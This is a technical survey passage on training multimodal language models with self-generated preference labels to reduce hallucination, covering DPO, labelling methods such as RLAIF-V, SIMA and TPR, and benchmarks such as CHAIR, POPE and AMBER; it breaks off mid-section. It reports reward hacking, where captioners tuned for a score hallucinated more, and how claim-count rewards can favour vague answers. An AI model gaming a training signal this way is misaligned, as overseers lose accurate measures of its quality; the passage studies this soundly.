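# Self-generated preference feedback in training multimodal language models and its effect on trustworthiness

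## Background: preference training for models that see, and how their truthfulness is tested

Self-generated preference feedback trains a language model on its own judgements of its own answers. The model writes several answers to a request, the model or an earlier copy of it marks one answer as better than another, and training then makes answers like the better one more probable. A multimodal language model (abbreviated MLLM, LVLM or VLM) also takes images, and sometimes video or audio, as input. Researchers have applied self-generated feedback to these models mainly to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support. Most of them use "trustworthiness" to mean only a low rate of hallucination. Most of their experiments use small open models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, that describe photographs or answer questions about them.

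### How a multimodal model is built

The usual design has three parts, as Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe it. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A connector converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take in alongside its vectors for words. The language model then does what it does with plain text: it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a decoding procedure picks one. Write $x$ for the input, meaning the image and the request together, and $y$ for an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

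$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model conditions each token's probability on the preceding tokens, $y_{<t}$, as well as on the image, and either can make that probability high.

Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then join them by training on pairs of images and captions, and then fine-tune the combined model on instructions about images with example answers. Preference training comes after these stages and changes a model that can already hold a conversation about a picture.

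### Why such models hallucinate

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with an oven, a sink and a bare wall, and the model describes it as "a kitchen with an oven, a sink and a clock on the wall." The encoder may have mistaken some round shape for a clock. Or the model may have relied little on the photograph and added the clock because descriptions of kitchens often mention one. This tendency to produce words that usually go together is called the language prior.

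Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tried to separate the two causes in older captioning systems. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions the captioners' errors resembled. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The image model's top guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's first guess for the last word was "fork". The captioners that hallucinated more made errors closer to those of the language model.

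The same experiments include an early, clear case of what later papers call reward hacking, in which the training score improves but the thing it was meant to measure does not. Several of the captioners had a second version, tuned with reinforcement learning to raise CIDEr, a measure of likeness to human captions. For the captioner TopDown, the CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. The effect did not appear in every system.

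The problem persisted with larger language models. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, for short captions and found hallucinated objects in 32.7% of them, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, a smaller captioning model that predates chat models. They suspected that the instruction data was the cause. Text-only language models had written much of it, and it is long and rich in plausible detail. The researchers also found that about half of the objects the models invented on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, were among the ten most frequent in the collection. In photographs of a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table.

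Those shares are suggestive, but a model that mentions common objects more often will also be wrong about them more often. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) made a better-controlled comparison by holding the objects fixed and changing the scene. They found that a scene makes models more likely to hallucinate the objects typical of it. They took the ten most common objects in a type of room and compared how often a model hallucinated them over the whole test with how often it did so in pictures of that room. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate rose from 25.2% to 41.8% in living rooms and from 18.9% to 23.9% in kitchens. For GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image-reading model that year, it rose by an average of 5 points over four scenes.

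Yu and colleagues, in *RLHF-V*, attribute hallucination partly to mismatches between text and image in the training data. Captions from the web often describe things that the picture does not show. Developers also crop images at random to vary the data, and a crop can cut the clock out of a photograph while the caption still mentions it. When the team added cropping back to their own training, the share of answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, a difference of six answers on their 146 test items. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, argue that hallucination can persist even when the language model is factual and the image encoder is good, because the problem lies in how the two are joined and the combined model gives text priority over the image.

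### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Instruction tuning gives a model good answers to copy, but it doesn't show the model bad answers, such as the clock sentence, marked as wrong. A preference pair contains both a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same image and request (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the kitchen example, $y_w$ might be "A kitchen with an oven and a sink" and $y_l$ the sentence with the clock.

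The two answers in a preference pair differ in more than the quality the labeller wants to teach. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues write the difference as a sum, $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$, where $Y_p$ is that quality, $Y_s$ is a shallow regularity that happens to go with it, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. In the kitchen pair, $Y_p$ is the absence of the invented clock. But the chosen answer is also shorter, so a model trained on thousands of such pairs could learn to say less ($Y_s$) without learning to check its answer against the image.

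Most of the work on multimodal models turns pairs into training with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text models. Their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It gives every answer a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and lets the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ depend only on the difference between two rewards:

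$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the labels and then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

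The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for distance from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate. This objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

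The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair share the same $x$, so the two $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains only quantities that a language model computes anyway. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for the log ratio of an answer, which compares its probability under the model in training with its probability under the reference model:

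$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the image together with the request; $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and the rejected answer.
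- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, whose parameters stay fixed.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to its reference. A larger value means less drift.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns any number into a probability.

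Before the first training step, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss on the kitchen pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training moves the log ratio of the chosen answer to $+2$ and that of the clock answer to $-3$, the difference times $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula then gives a probability of 0.62 that the chosen answer wins, and the loss falls to 0.47. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make a model degenerate.

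The quantity inside the loss has a use of its own. For any answer,

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the implied reward: $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference. In the calculation above it is 0.2 for the chosen answer and $-0.3$ for the clock answer. A model that has gone through DPO therefore comes with a scoring rule for answers, and no one has to train a separate judge to obtain it. The scores allow comparison only between answers to the same request, since adding any function of $x$ to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the best model. They are also sums over tokens, which lets length interfere. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, divide the score by the number of tokens for this reason when they use it to pick the best of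 several answers.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The loss also has no term for whether an answer is true. The image is part of $x$, but the only information about whether the clock exists comes from which answer the labeller preferred. If the labels were swapped, the same loss would train the model to mention clocks that aren't there.

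### Where the labels came from

Preference training for multimodal models began with human feedback. For LLaVA-RLHF (2023), the first well-known attempt to apply RLHF to an open multimodal model, annotators labelled about 10,000 pairs of responses. The developers trained a reward model on these labels, gave it extra text descriptions of the images to help it check facts, and then ran reinforcement learning on a further 72,000 items.

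Yu and colleagues argued in *RLHF-V* that ranking long answers is ambiguous, because one description may get the clock right and the chairs wrong while another does the reverse. They had annotators rewrite the false segments instead. The corrected text became $y_w$ and the original became $y_l$, so the two differed only where the model had been wrong. Their set covered 1,400 prompts, with answers averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects. They also changed the loss to weight tokens in corrected segments five times as heavily as the rest. With 200 of these items, they matched the hallucination rate achieved with about ten times as many of LLaVA-RLHF's rankings. Their paper ends with a plan to collect preferences from multimodal models once such models are reliable enough.

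Other work had already replaced human annotators with GPT-4V. *Silkie* (2023), whose data set is called VLFeedback, gave GPT-4V a written guideline similar to the instructions a human annotator would get. On its helpfulness scale, 1 means that an answer is not relevant to the request, and 5 means that it gives valuable insights and improves the user's understanding of the image. A higher-rated answer is then paired with a lower-rated one to form a preference pair. These labels are cheaper than human ones, but in the human evaluation for *RLHF-V*, 45.9% of GPT-4V's own answers contained obvious hallucinations. Yu and colleagues add in *RLAIF-V* that the practice mostly transfers ability from a stronger commercial model to a weaker one. It offers no guidance for a developer who has no stronger model to use.

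The idea of dropping the outside judge came from text-only work. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that human labels may limit a model to human performance, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the language model. They prompted a single model, Llama 2 70B, to write answers and grade them, built preference pairs from the grades, trained with DPO, and repeated the cycle three times. By their measures, both the answers and the grading improved, and the final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that the method does poorly on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how well it reads.

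Zhou and colleagues raised the same concern about descriptions of photographs when they extended the idea to images. A model whose language prior put the clock into the sentence may rely on the same prior when it grades the sentence. Much of the case for self-labelling depends on whether the model relies on that prior less when checking than when writing, which is an empirical question.

### Three questions to ask of any method

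The word "self" in a method's name can refer to several things, depending on who writes the answers, who labels them, and what information comes from outside the model. Strictly speaking, self-generated feedback concerns only the labelling. A model can write all the answers in its training set, which makes them on-policy data, while a person or a stronger model judges them all. A model can also judge answers itself with a good deal of outside help.

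| Method | Who writes the answers | Who labels them | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, from Yu and colleagues | Muffin, an open model; people rewrite the false segments | People | Human corrections |
| RLAIF-V 7B, from Yu and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 7B, the model in training | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | The verdicts of a larger model |
| RLAIF-V 12B, from Yu and colleagues | OmniLMM 12B, the model in training | OmniLMM 12B | A text model that splits answers into single claims |
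| CSR, from Zhou and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, the model in training | The same model's probabilities, combined with an image-matching score | CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a text fits an image |
| Self-rewarding, from Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, the model in training | Llama 2 70B | A grading prompt |

The two versions of RLAIF-V show why the distinction is useful. They use nearly the same procedure, but only the 12B version uses self-labels. A drop in hallucination in the 7B version is therefore evidence for the procedure and for on-policy answers, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can judge itself.

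### Tests that count objects in a description

The oldest test still in wide use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, from Rohrbach and colleagues. It consists of two fractions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all sentences}\}|}$$

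Lower is better for both. A program reduces each word of the caption to the singular, looks it up in a list of synonyms for the 80 COCO objects ("player" counts as "person"), and checks the result against a list of objects known to be in the photograph. That reference list combines the COCO object labels with the objects named in captions written by people. Using only one of these sources makes the measured rate too high, because people leave objects out of captions, and the labels include "dining table" but not coffee tables.

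In a set of four captions, the kitchen sentence mentions an oven, a sink and a clock (the wall does not count because it is not one of the 80 objects). "A dog on a couch" mentions two objects, "a man on a horse beside a truck" three, and "a cat next to a bowl" two. Only the clock is absent from its photograph, so CHAIR$_i$ is 1 out of 10, or 10%, and CHAIR$_s$ is 1 out of 4, or 25%. If the kitchen sentence had also mentioned a bottle that was not in the photograph, CHAIR$_i$ would rise to 2 out of 11, about 18%, and CHAIR$_s$ would stay at 25%.

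Captioning models in 2018 wrote one sentence per image. Current models write paragraphs, and many papers now compute CHAIR$_s$ over whole captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) has a typical setup, with the prompt "Please help me describe the image in detail." and a limit of 512 new tokens. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses the same limit and draws 500 photographs at random from the COCO validation set. Since a model can lower both CHAIR fractions by mentioning fewer things, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption names.

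Object HalBench applies the same kind of count to detailed descriptions of COCO images. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues used eight different prompts to make the results more stable. They report the percentage of responses with at least one hallucinated object (the response-level rate, corresponding to CHAIR$_s$) and the percentage of object mentions that are hallucinated (the mention-level rate, corresponding to CHAIR$_i$). The benchmark again identifies hallucinations by comparing the objects mentioned with object labels.

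### Tests that ask yes or no

Li and colleagues found that CHAIR scores changed with the wording of the prompt. LLaVA's sentence-level score nearly doubled, from 32.7 to 62.7, when they replaced "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image". Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces the description with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a clock in the image?", so responses can be scored with only an answer key.

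Half of the questions ask about objects that are in the image, and the rest ask about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways. The random setting uses any absent object, the popular setting uses the absent objects most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial setting uses those that most often occur with objects in the image. For example, an adversarial question might ask about a clock in a kitchen that has none. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the full version as 500 images from each of three data sets, with six questions per image in each setting, for a total of 27,000 questions.

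The scores are accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall), with "yes" as the positive answer. F1 should be read together with accuracy and the share of yes answers. In the random setting, MultiModal-GPT had 100% recall and 50.03% accuracy, as a model would if it answered yes to almost every question, yet its F1 was 66.68.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has a descriptive part and a yes-or-no part. Its 1,004 images were chosen from test sets and copyright-free collections to avoid pictures that models had already trained on. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as the floor, along with their attributes and whether pairs of objects touch. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to imagine. A program does the scoring without a language model. It extracts the nouns from a description, keeps those on AMBER's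 object list, and computes four numbers per answer, which it then averages.

Suppose the annotators of the kitchen photograph listed an oven, a sink, a cabinet, a window and the floor as present, and a clock as likely to be imagined. The sentence about the oven, the sink and the clock then has a CHAIR of 1/3, the share of mentioned objects that are absent. Its Cover is 2/5, the share of objects listed as present that the answer mentions, and for this metric higher is better. Hal is 1 because the answer contains at least one hallucination. Cog is 1/3, the share of mentioned objects that were listed as likely to be imagined. Cover helps identify models that avoid hallucinations by mentioning few objects. In the original results, MiniGPT-4 covered 63.0% of the objects with a CHAIR of 13.6%, while Qwen-VL had a CHAIR of only 5.5% but covered 49.4%.

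The yes-or-no questions in AMBER cover the existence, state, number and actions of objects, and contact between them. AMBER reports accuracy over all these questions, but computes precision and recall on those whose correct answer is "no". F1 scores from AMBER and POPE therefore measure different things, even though both come from yes-or-no questions. Some papers report only one part of AMBER. For example, Yu and colleagues use only the yes-or-no part in *RLAIF-V*.

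### Tests that rely on a reader

In three further tests, a person or a language model reads the whole answer, because a list of objects cannot show whether the answer gives the right time on a clock.

Most questions in MMHal-Bench, which accompanied LLaVA-RLHF, can be answered in a few words. GPT-4 compares the model's answer with a human answer and a handful of object labels, without seeing the image. It then gives an overall score and a rate of hallucinated answers. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues found these reference texts too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they kept GPT-4's score for informativeness but had people judge hallucination. The 2024 RLAIF-V paper went back to GPT-4 for both. Hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench can therefore come from GPT-4 or from people, and comparing two papers requires checking which each one used.

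Human annotators judge all the answers in MHumanEval. Its 146 items, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench, include both long descriptions and short answers. In the original version, annotators marked every hallucinated segment and sorted it by type (object, position, number or other). The scores were the percentages of answers with a hallucination of each type and of any type. For RLAIF-V, annotators recorded only whether an answer contained any hallucination, to reduce costs. With 146 items, one answer accounts for about 0.7 percentage points.

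RefoMB, short for Reliable Free-format Multimodal Benchmark, comes from the RLAIF-V paper. It has 120 images with three instructions each, for 360 in total, covering reading text, creative writing and several kinds of reasoning as well as plain description. GPT-4, the judge, receives a written description of the image, 706 words long on average, and two answers, one from the model under test and one from GPT-4V. It decides which answer has fewer hallucinations and which is more helpful. The results are two win rates against GPT-4V, one for trustworthiness and one overall, where 50% means parity. Yu and colleagues had the judge read a description instead of looking at the image because GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, but people corrected and extended them over at least three rounds. On a sample of 100 comparisons, a human annotator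 agreed with RefoMB's verdict 96 times, against 85 times for MMHal-Bench.

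## Labels from the model's own verdicts

The most direct way to get a self-label is to ask the model to judge its own answers. Developers can ask about a whole answer, a sentence or a single factual claim, then turn the replies into preference pairs for DPO. Small open models judge short statements more reliably than paragraphs. The other inputs to the judgement also matter, since some of these methods supply a reference answer or check the result against human labels.

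### Judging a whole answer

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding text models grade one answer at a time. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces the grading prompt, which uses an additive five-point scale. An answer earns one point for being relevant to the request, another for covering a substantial part of it, and more for meeting other criteria. The model justifies the total score in at most 100 words, then states it.

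Yu and colleagues wrote a version of this prompt for images to compare with RLAIF-V. Its hallucination scale gives an answer one point for mentioning only objects that are in the image, one for getting their attributes and positions right, and one for getting the relations between them right. A separate three-point scale covers helpfulness.

Such a scale is coarse. A kitchen description with an invented clock loses the same point for objects as one with an invented clock, bottle and cat. If the two are otherwise equal, they tie and yield no preference pair, although the second is clearly worse. The model also has to find the errors itself in a paragraph where most statements may be true. Yu and colleagues found that people agreed with far fewer of these labels than with labels built from separate claims.

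SIMA, short for Self-Improvement Modality Alignment, uses a comparison instead of a grade. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, took 17,000 requests from LLaVA's instruction data and had the model answer each one twice, once by greedy decoding (always picking the most probable next token) and once by random sampling. The same model then receives the image and a prompt with these parts:

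- the request, a reference answer labelled "ground truth", and the two generated answers;
- three criteria, which are accuracy about objects, about the relationships between them and about their attributes, all measured against the reference;
- an instruction to choose the generated answer that agrees better with the reference, and never the reference itself;
- a fixed form for the reply, in which the model compares each answer with the reference and then gives the number of the better one;
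- two completed examples in that form.

Wang and colleagues added the criteria because a model given only the reference may choose the answer that resembles it in format, whatever the image shows. The criteria changed about 20% of the verdicts and brought them closer to human choices.

One example, a photograph of a fruit market, shows how loosely a verdict can depend on its stated reasons. Without the criteria, the model criticized the sampled answer for mentioning a phone and a backpack and called the greedy answer more accurate, but then chose the sampled one. With the criteria, it chose the greedy answer. But both replies wrongly listed the backpack as missing from the reference, which mentions a man wearing one, and neither reply noted that the greedy answer also mentioned a backpack.

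The reference answer gives the model substantial outside help. Wang and colleagues defend using it, arguing that the method adds no new data because the model has already trained on these answers. However, each verdict depends on text from instruction data that LLaVA's developers created with GPT-4. The model's task becomes comparing texts, which it could largely do without the image. Gaps in the reference also affect the verdict. As the object criterion is worded, an answer loses credit for naming a real object that the reference left out.

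*LLaVA-Critic* (2024) tested the simplest arrangement as a baseline, in which LLaVA-OneVision, an open multimodal model, wrote five answers per request and scored them without any training as a judge. Without a reference answer, the model has only the image and the candidate answer to judge from, and it may score an answer highly because it is fluent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) documents this effect in text-only arithmetic problems. A judge instructed to recompute the result still accepted 72% of wrong answers, while a judge that had to commit to its own answer first accepted about 1%.

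SIMA generates one answer by greedy decoding and the other by sampling, and the two kinds of text differ systematically. Wang and colleagues suggest that sampling at a higher temperature (with more randomness) produces more hallucinations. If the model usually prefers the greedy answer, training will also favour other traits typical of greedy text, even those unrelated to the image.

### How RLAIF-V checks an answer claim by claim

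RLAIF-V avoids both the mismatch in decoding and the judgement of whole paragraphs. Its labelling procedure has seven steps:

1. The model answers the same request several times. Only the random seed changes, while the image, the wording and the decoding settings stay the same.
2. A text-only language model splits each answer into short, self-contained factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. The text model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question without adding content. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
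4. The labeller receives the image and one question at a time. The developers record $p_{\text{yes}}$, the probability that its reply is "Yes" or "yes", and $p_{\text{no}}$, the same for "No" or "no".
5. A claim counts as rejected if $p_{\text{no}} > p_{\text{yes}}$. With $n_{\text{rej}}$ for the number of rejected claims in an answer, the answer's score is $S = -n_{\text{rej}}$.
6. Any two answers to the same request with unequal scores can form a pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes $y_w$. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per request, picked at random, to save training time.
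7. They drop pairs whose chosen answer is too short, so that chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word on average.

The first step deals with the shallow regularities that Yu and colleagues call $Y_s$ in *RLHF-V*. The same model generates both answers under the same settings, so a stylistic habit should appear about equally often in chosen and rejected answers, unless the habit affects the score. When the team replaced the chosen answers with human-written ones, the labels became more accurate but training worked less well, which they attribute to differences in style.

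For the kitchen photograph with an oven, a sink and a bare wall, suppose the model produces three answers:

- Answer A: "A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a clock on the wall."
- Answer B: "A kitchen with an oven, a sink and a bare wall."
- Answer C: "A kitchen with an oven, a bottle by the sink and a wall clock that reads ten past eleven."

The probabilities in the table are invented. They don't quite add up to 1 because the model gives a little probability to other replies.

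| Claim | Found in | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an oven | A, B, C | 0.97 | 0.02 | no |
| There is a sink | A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.04 | no |
| There is a clock on the wall | A, C | 0.31 | 0.66 | yes |
| The wall is bare | B | 0.58 | 0.39 | no |
| The clock reads ten past eleven | C | 0.22 | 0.71 | yes |
| There is a bottle by the sink | C | 0.44 | 0.52 | yes |

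Answer B has no rejected claims, A has one and C has three, so the scores are 0, −1 and −3. Three pairs are possible: B over A, B over C, and A over C.

A preference label here means only that one answer has fewer detected errors than another, so the chosen answer in some training pairs still contains a false description. In the pair of A over C, for example, the chosen answer contains the invented clock. The count also depends on how the text model divides the answer into claims. C's invented clock counts as two errors, one for the clock and one for the time, so elaborating on an error raises the count. The labeller's confidence affects the count only through which of the two probabilities is higher, so the doubtful bottle counts as much against C as the time on the clock.

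A yes-or-no question still states the candidate claim, which may bias the model towards answering yes. If a labeller answered yes to nearly every question, as MultiModal-GPT did on POPE, almost every answer it labelled would score 0 and the procedure would produce few pairs. A weaker bias would leave some hallucinations undetected. Neither would reverse a label by itself, since both answers in a pair go through the same check. Uneven errors could reverse one, for example if the labeller rejected a true claim in one answer and accepted a false claim in the other.

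### What RLAIF-V takes from outside

Yu and colleagues used a copy of OmniLMM 12B that had not gone through RLHF as the labeller for the 12B version, so its verdicts did not introduce human preferences from that kind of training.

The text model is separate from the model being trained. It is a Llama 3 8B model, which Yu and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples each of splitting answers into claims and writing questions, all produced by the much larger Llama 3 70B. Neither Llama model sees the image, so neither can contribute knowledge of what it shows. But the text model's output determines which claims the labeller checks. If it drops a claim, an error in that claim goes unpenalised, and if it misstates a claim, the verdict applies to a claim that isn't in the answer. Negative statements are a particular risk. The prompt for writing questions requires each question to keep any "no"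 or "not" from its claim, because otherwise the meaning of "yes" would flip.

Checking claims also takes much longer than training on the results. On a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, Yu and colleagues needed 50 hours to collect the data for the 12B model over four rounds and 8 hours to train it.

### Whether counting rejected claims rewards saying less

The score does not penalize omissions, so an answer can reach the best possible score, 0, either by being right or by claiming almost nothing. "This is a kitchen" would tie with Answer B and beat Answer A, even though Answer A correctly names two objects that the short answer omits.

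The effect is stronger than such extreme cases suggest. Suppose every claim has the same 10% chance of rejection, independently of the others. An answer with ten claims then averages one rejected claim, and an answer with five averages 0.5. The shorter answer has fewer rejected claims in 48% of comparisons and more in 18%, and the rest are ties that yield no pair. The shorter answer is therefore preferred in more than twice as many pairs as the longer one, even though the claims in both are equally reliable.

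Dividing the number of rejected claims by the total would remove that advantage. Answer A, with one of its three claims rejected, would then have a rejected share of 33%. But padding an answer with correct claims would lower its share. If A also correctly mentioned a floor, a ceiling and a door, its share would fall to 17%, even though it would still include the rejected claim about the clock.

Yu and colleagues tried both scores. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built from counts and 83.3% of those built from shares. After training on pairs built from counts, 13.3% of descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 27.1% after training on pairs built from shares. These results favour the count for reducing errors, but they don't show that it leaves descriptions equally complete, because none of the tests (Object HalBench, MHumanEval and AMBER's yes-or-no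 questions) measures how much of an image a description covers.

The length filter is meant to stop the model from learning to be brief. In the kitchen example, the chosen answer is shorter in all three pairs, by 2 words for B over A, 8 for B over C and 6 for A over C. Removing the pairs with the largest length differences weakens the link between being short and being chosen. But the limit applies to the average difference across the whole set, so single pairs can still differ by more than a word.

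The filter also counts words, while the score depends on claims, and an answer can make fewer claims without getting shorter. The splitting step leaves out opinions, so "The room has a warm and welcoming atmosphere" adds eight words but nothing to check. An answer that replaces mentions of two objects with such a sentence would pass the length filter and score better on average. The procedure therefore does much less to stop the model from learning to be vague than from learning to be brief.

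Yu and colleagues give one example that fits this worry. When asked for the main colours in a picture of a room, their 12B model mentioned neutral tones, "pops of color" in the artwork and an atmosphere of elegance, while GPT-4V described a renovation before and after and listed colours for the walls, floor and furniture. A single example cannot show how common this is. The 12B model's overall win rate on RefoMB, which takes helpfulness into account, rose from 18.5% to 28.3% with training, which is evidence against the worry.

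### Building pairs from checked passages

RLAIF-V can only choose among answers the model happened to write, which is how it arrives at the pair of A over C. In *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that the chosen answer in such a pair still contains errors, and that the two answers may differ too little for the model to learn much. In their method, Topic-level Preference Rewriting (TPR), the model assembles a better and a worse answer from passages it has written.

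The model writes ten answers and splits them into claims. It then groups claims about the same topic, such as the kitchen wall. Two claims go in the same group only if the model classifies them as sharing a topic and CLIP, an image-matching model, links them to similar regions of the picture. The second condition separates, for example, similar descriptions of two different people.

The model generates more alternatives by turning each claim into an open question and answering it. "There is a clock on the wall" might become "What is on the wall?", which could produce "The wall is bare." Unlike a yes-or-no question, an open question can leave out the doubtful detail. The labeller then scores every alternative by $p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$, so the scores reflect its confidence, unlike those in RLAIF-V. With the invented probabilities above, the bare wall scores 0.19 and the clock −0.35.

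One of the original answers serves as a template. In the basic version, the model rewrites the template with the highest-scoring alternative for each topic to make $y_w$, and with the lowest-scoring one to make $y_l$, keeping as much of the template's wording as possible. In a second version, He and colleagues make the rejected answers harder to tell from the chosen ones as training goes on. They use the lowest-scoring alternatives for the first 60% of the rounds, then alternatives from the bottom 20%, and finally alternatives between the 20th and 40th percentiles.

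LLaVA-NeXT 34B does the scoring in the main TPR experiments, so most TPR results don't involve self-labels. In a variant called TPR-SL, LLaVA-1.5 7B scores its own passages. It also does the splitting and rewriting, so TPR-SL doesn't need a separate text model like the one in RLAIF-V.

Rewriting gives close control over how two answers differ, but the difference can still be an omission. In one example from He and colleagues, a description of a table with two pizzas, the chosen answer leaves out two people and a bowl from the template without replacing them. In another pair, about a crowd outside a building, the harder rejected answer is the original text, and the chosen answer is the same text without its mention of umbrellas. If the umbrellas were imaginary, the deletion is correct. But training on such a pair teaches the model to remove a doubtful detail, while the kitchen example would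 teach it to replace a wrong one.

### OSCAR: searching over sentences

A harmless sentence can still lead to errors later. After "The kitchen is fully equipped", a model is likely to list appliances whether or not they are there. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to account for this by looking ahead while the answer is still incomplete. Its method, Online Self-Calibration (OSCAR, unrelated to the older captioning model of that name), relies on the same difference between checking and writing as RLAIF-V. In the paper's example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a clock on a wall that has none, but answers "No" when asked whether there is a clock in the image.

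OSCAR uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Each point in the tree is a partial answer, $s$, and each branch from it is a possible next sentence, $a$. The search repeats four operations. It first follows existing branches, at each point taking the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of how good the sentence is, $p(a \mid s)$ is the model's probability for it, adjusted for length, and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$, which Chen and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly. When the search reaches the end of the existing branches, the model samples several new sentences. The system discards near-duplicates, scores each remaining sentence, and passes the results back up the tree.

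The value has two parts. For the first, the model reads the image and the new sentence and judges whether the sentence mentions any object that is not present. The probability of "No" is the sentence's score:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = p_\theta(\text{No} \mid \text{image}, \text{question about the sentence})$$

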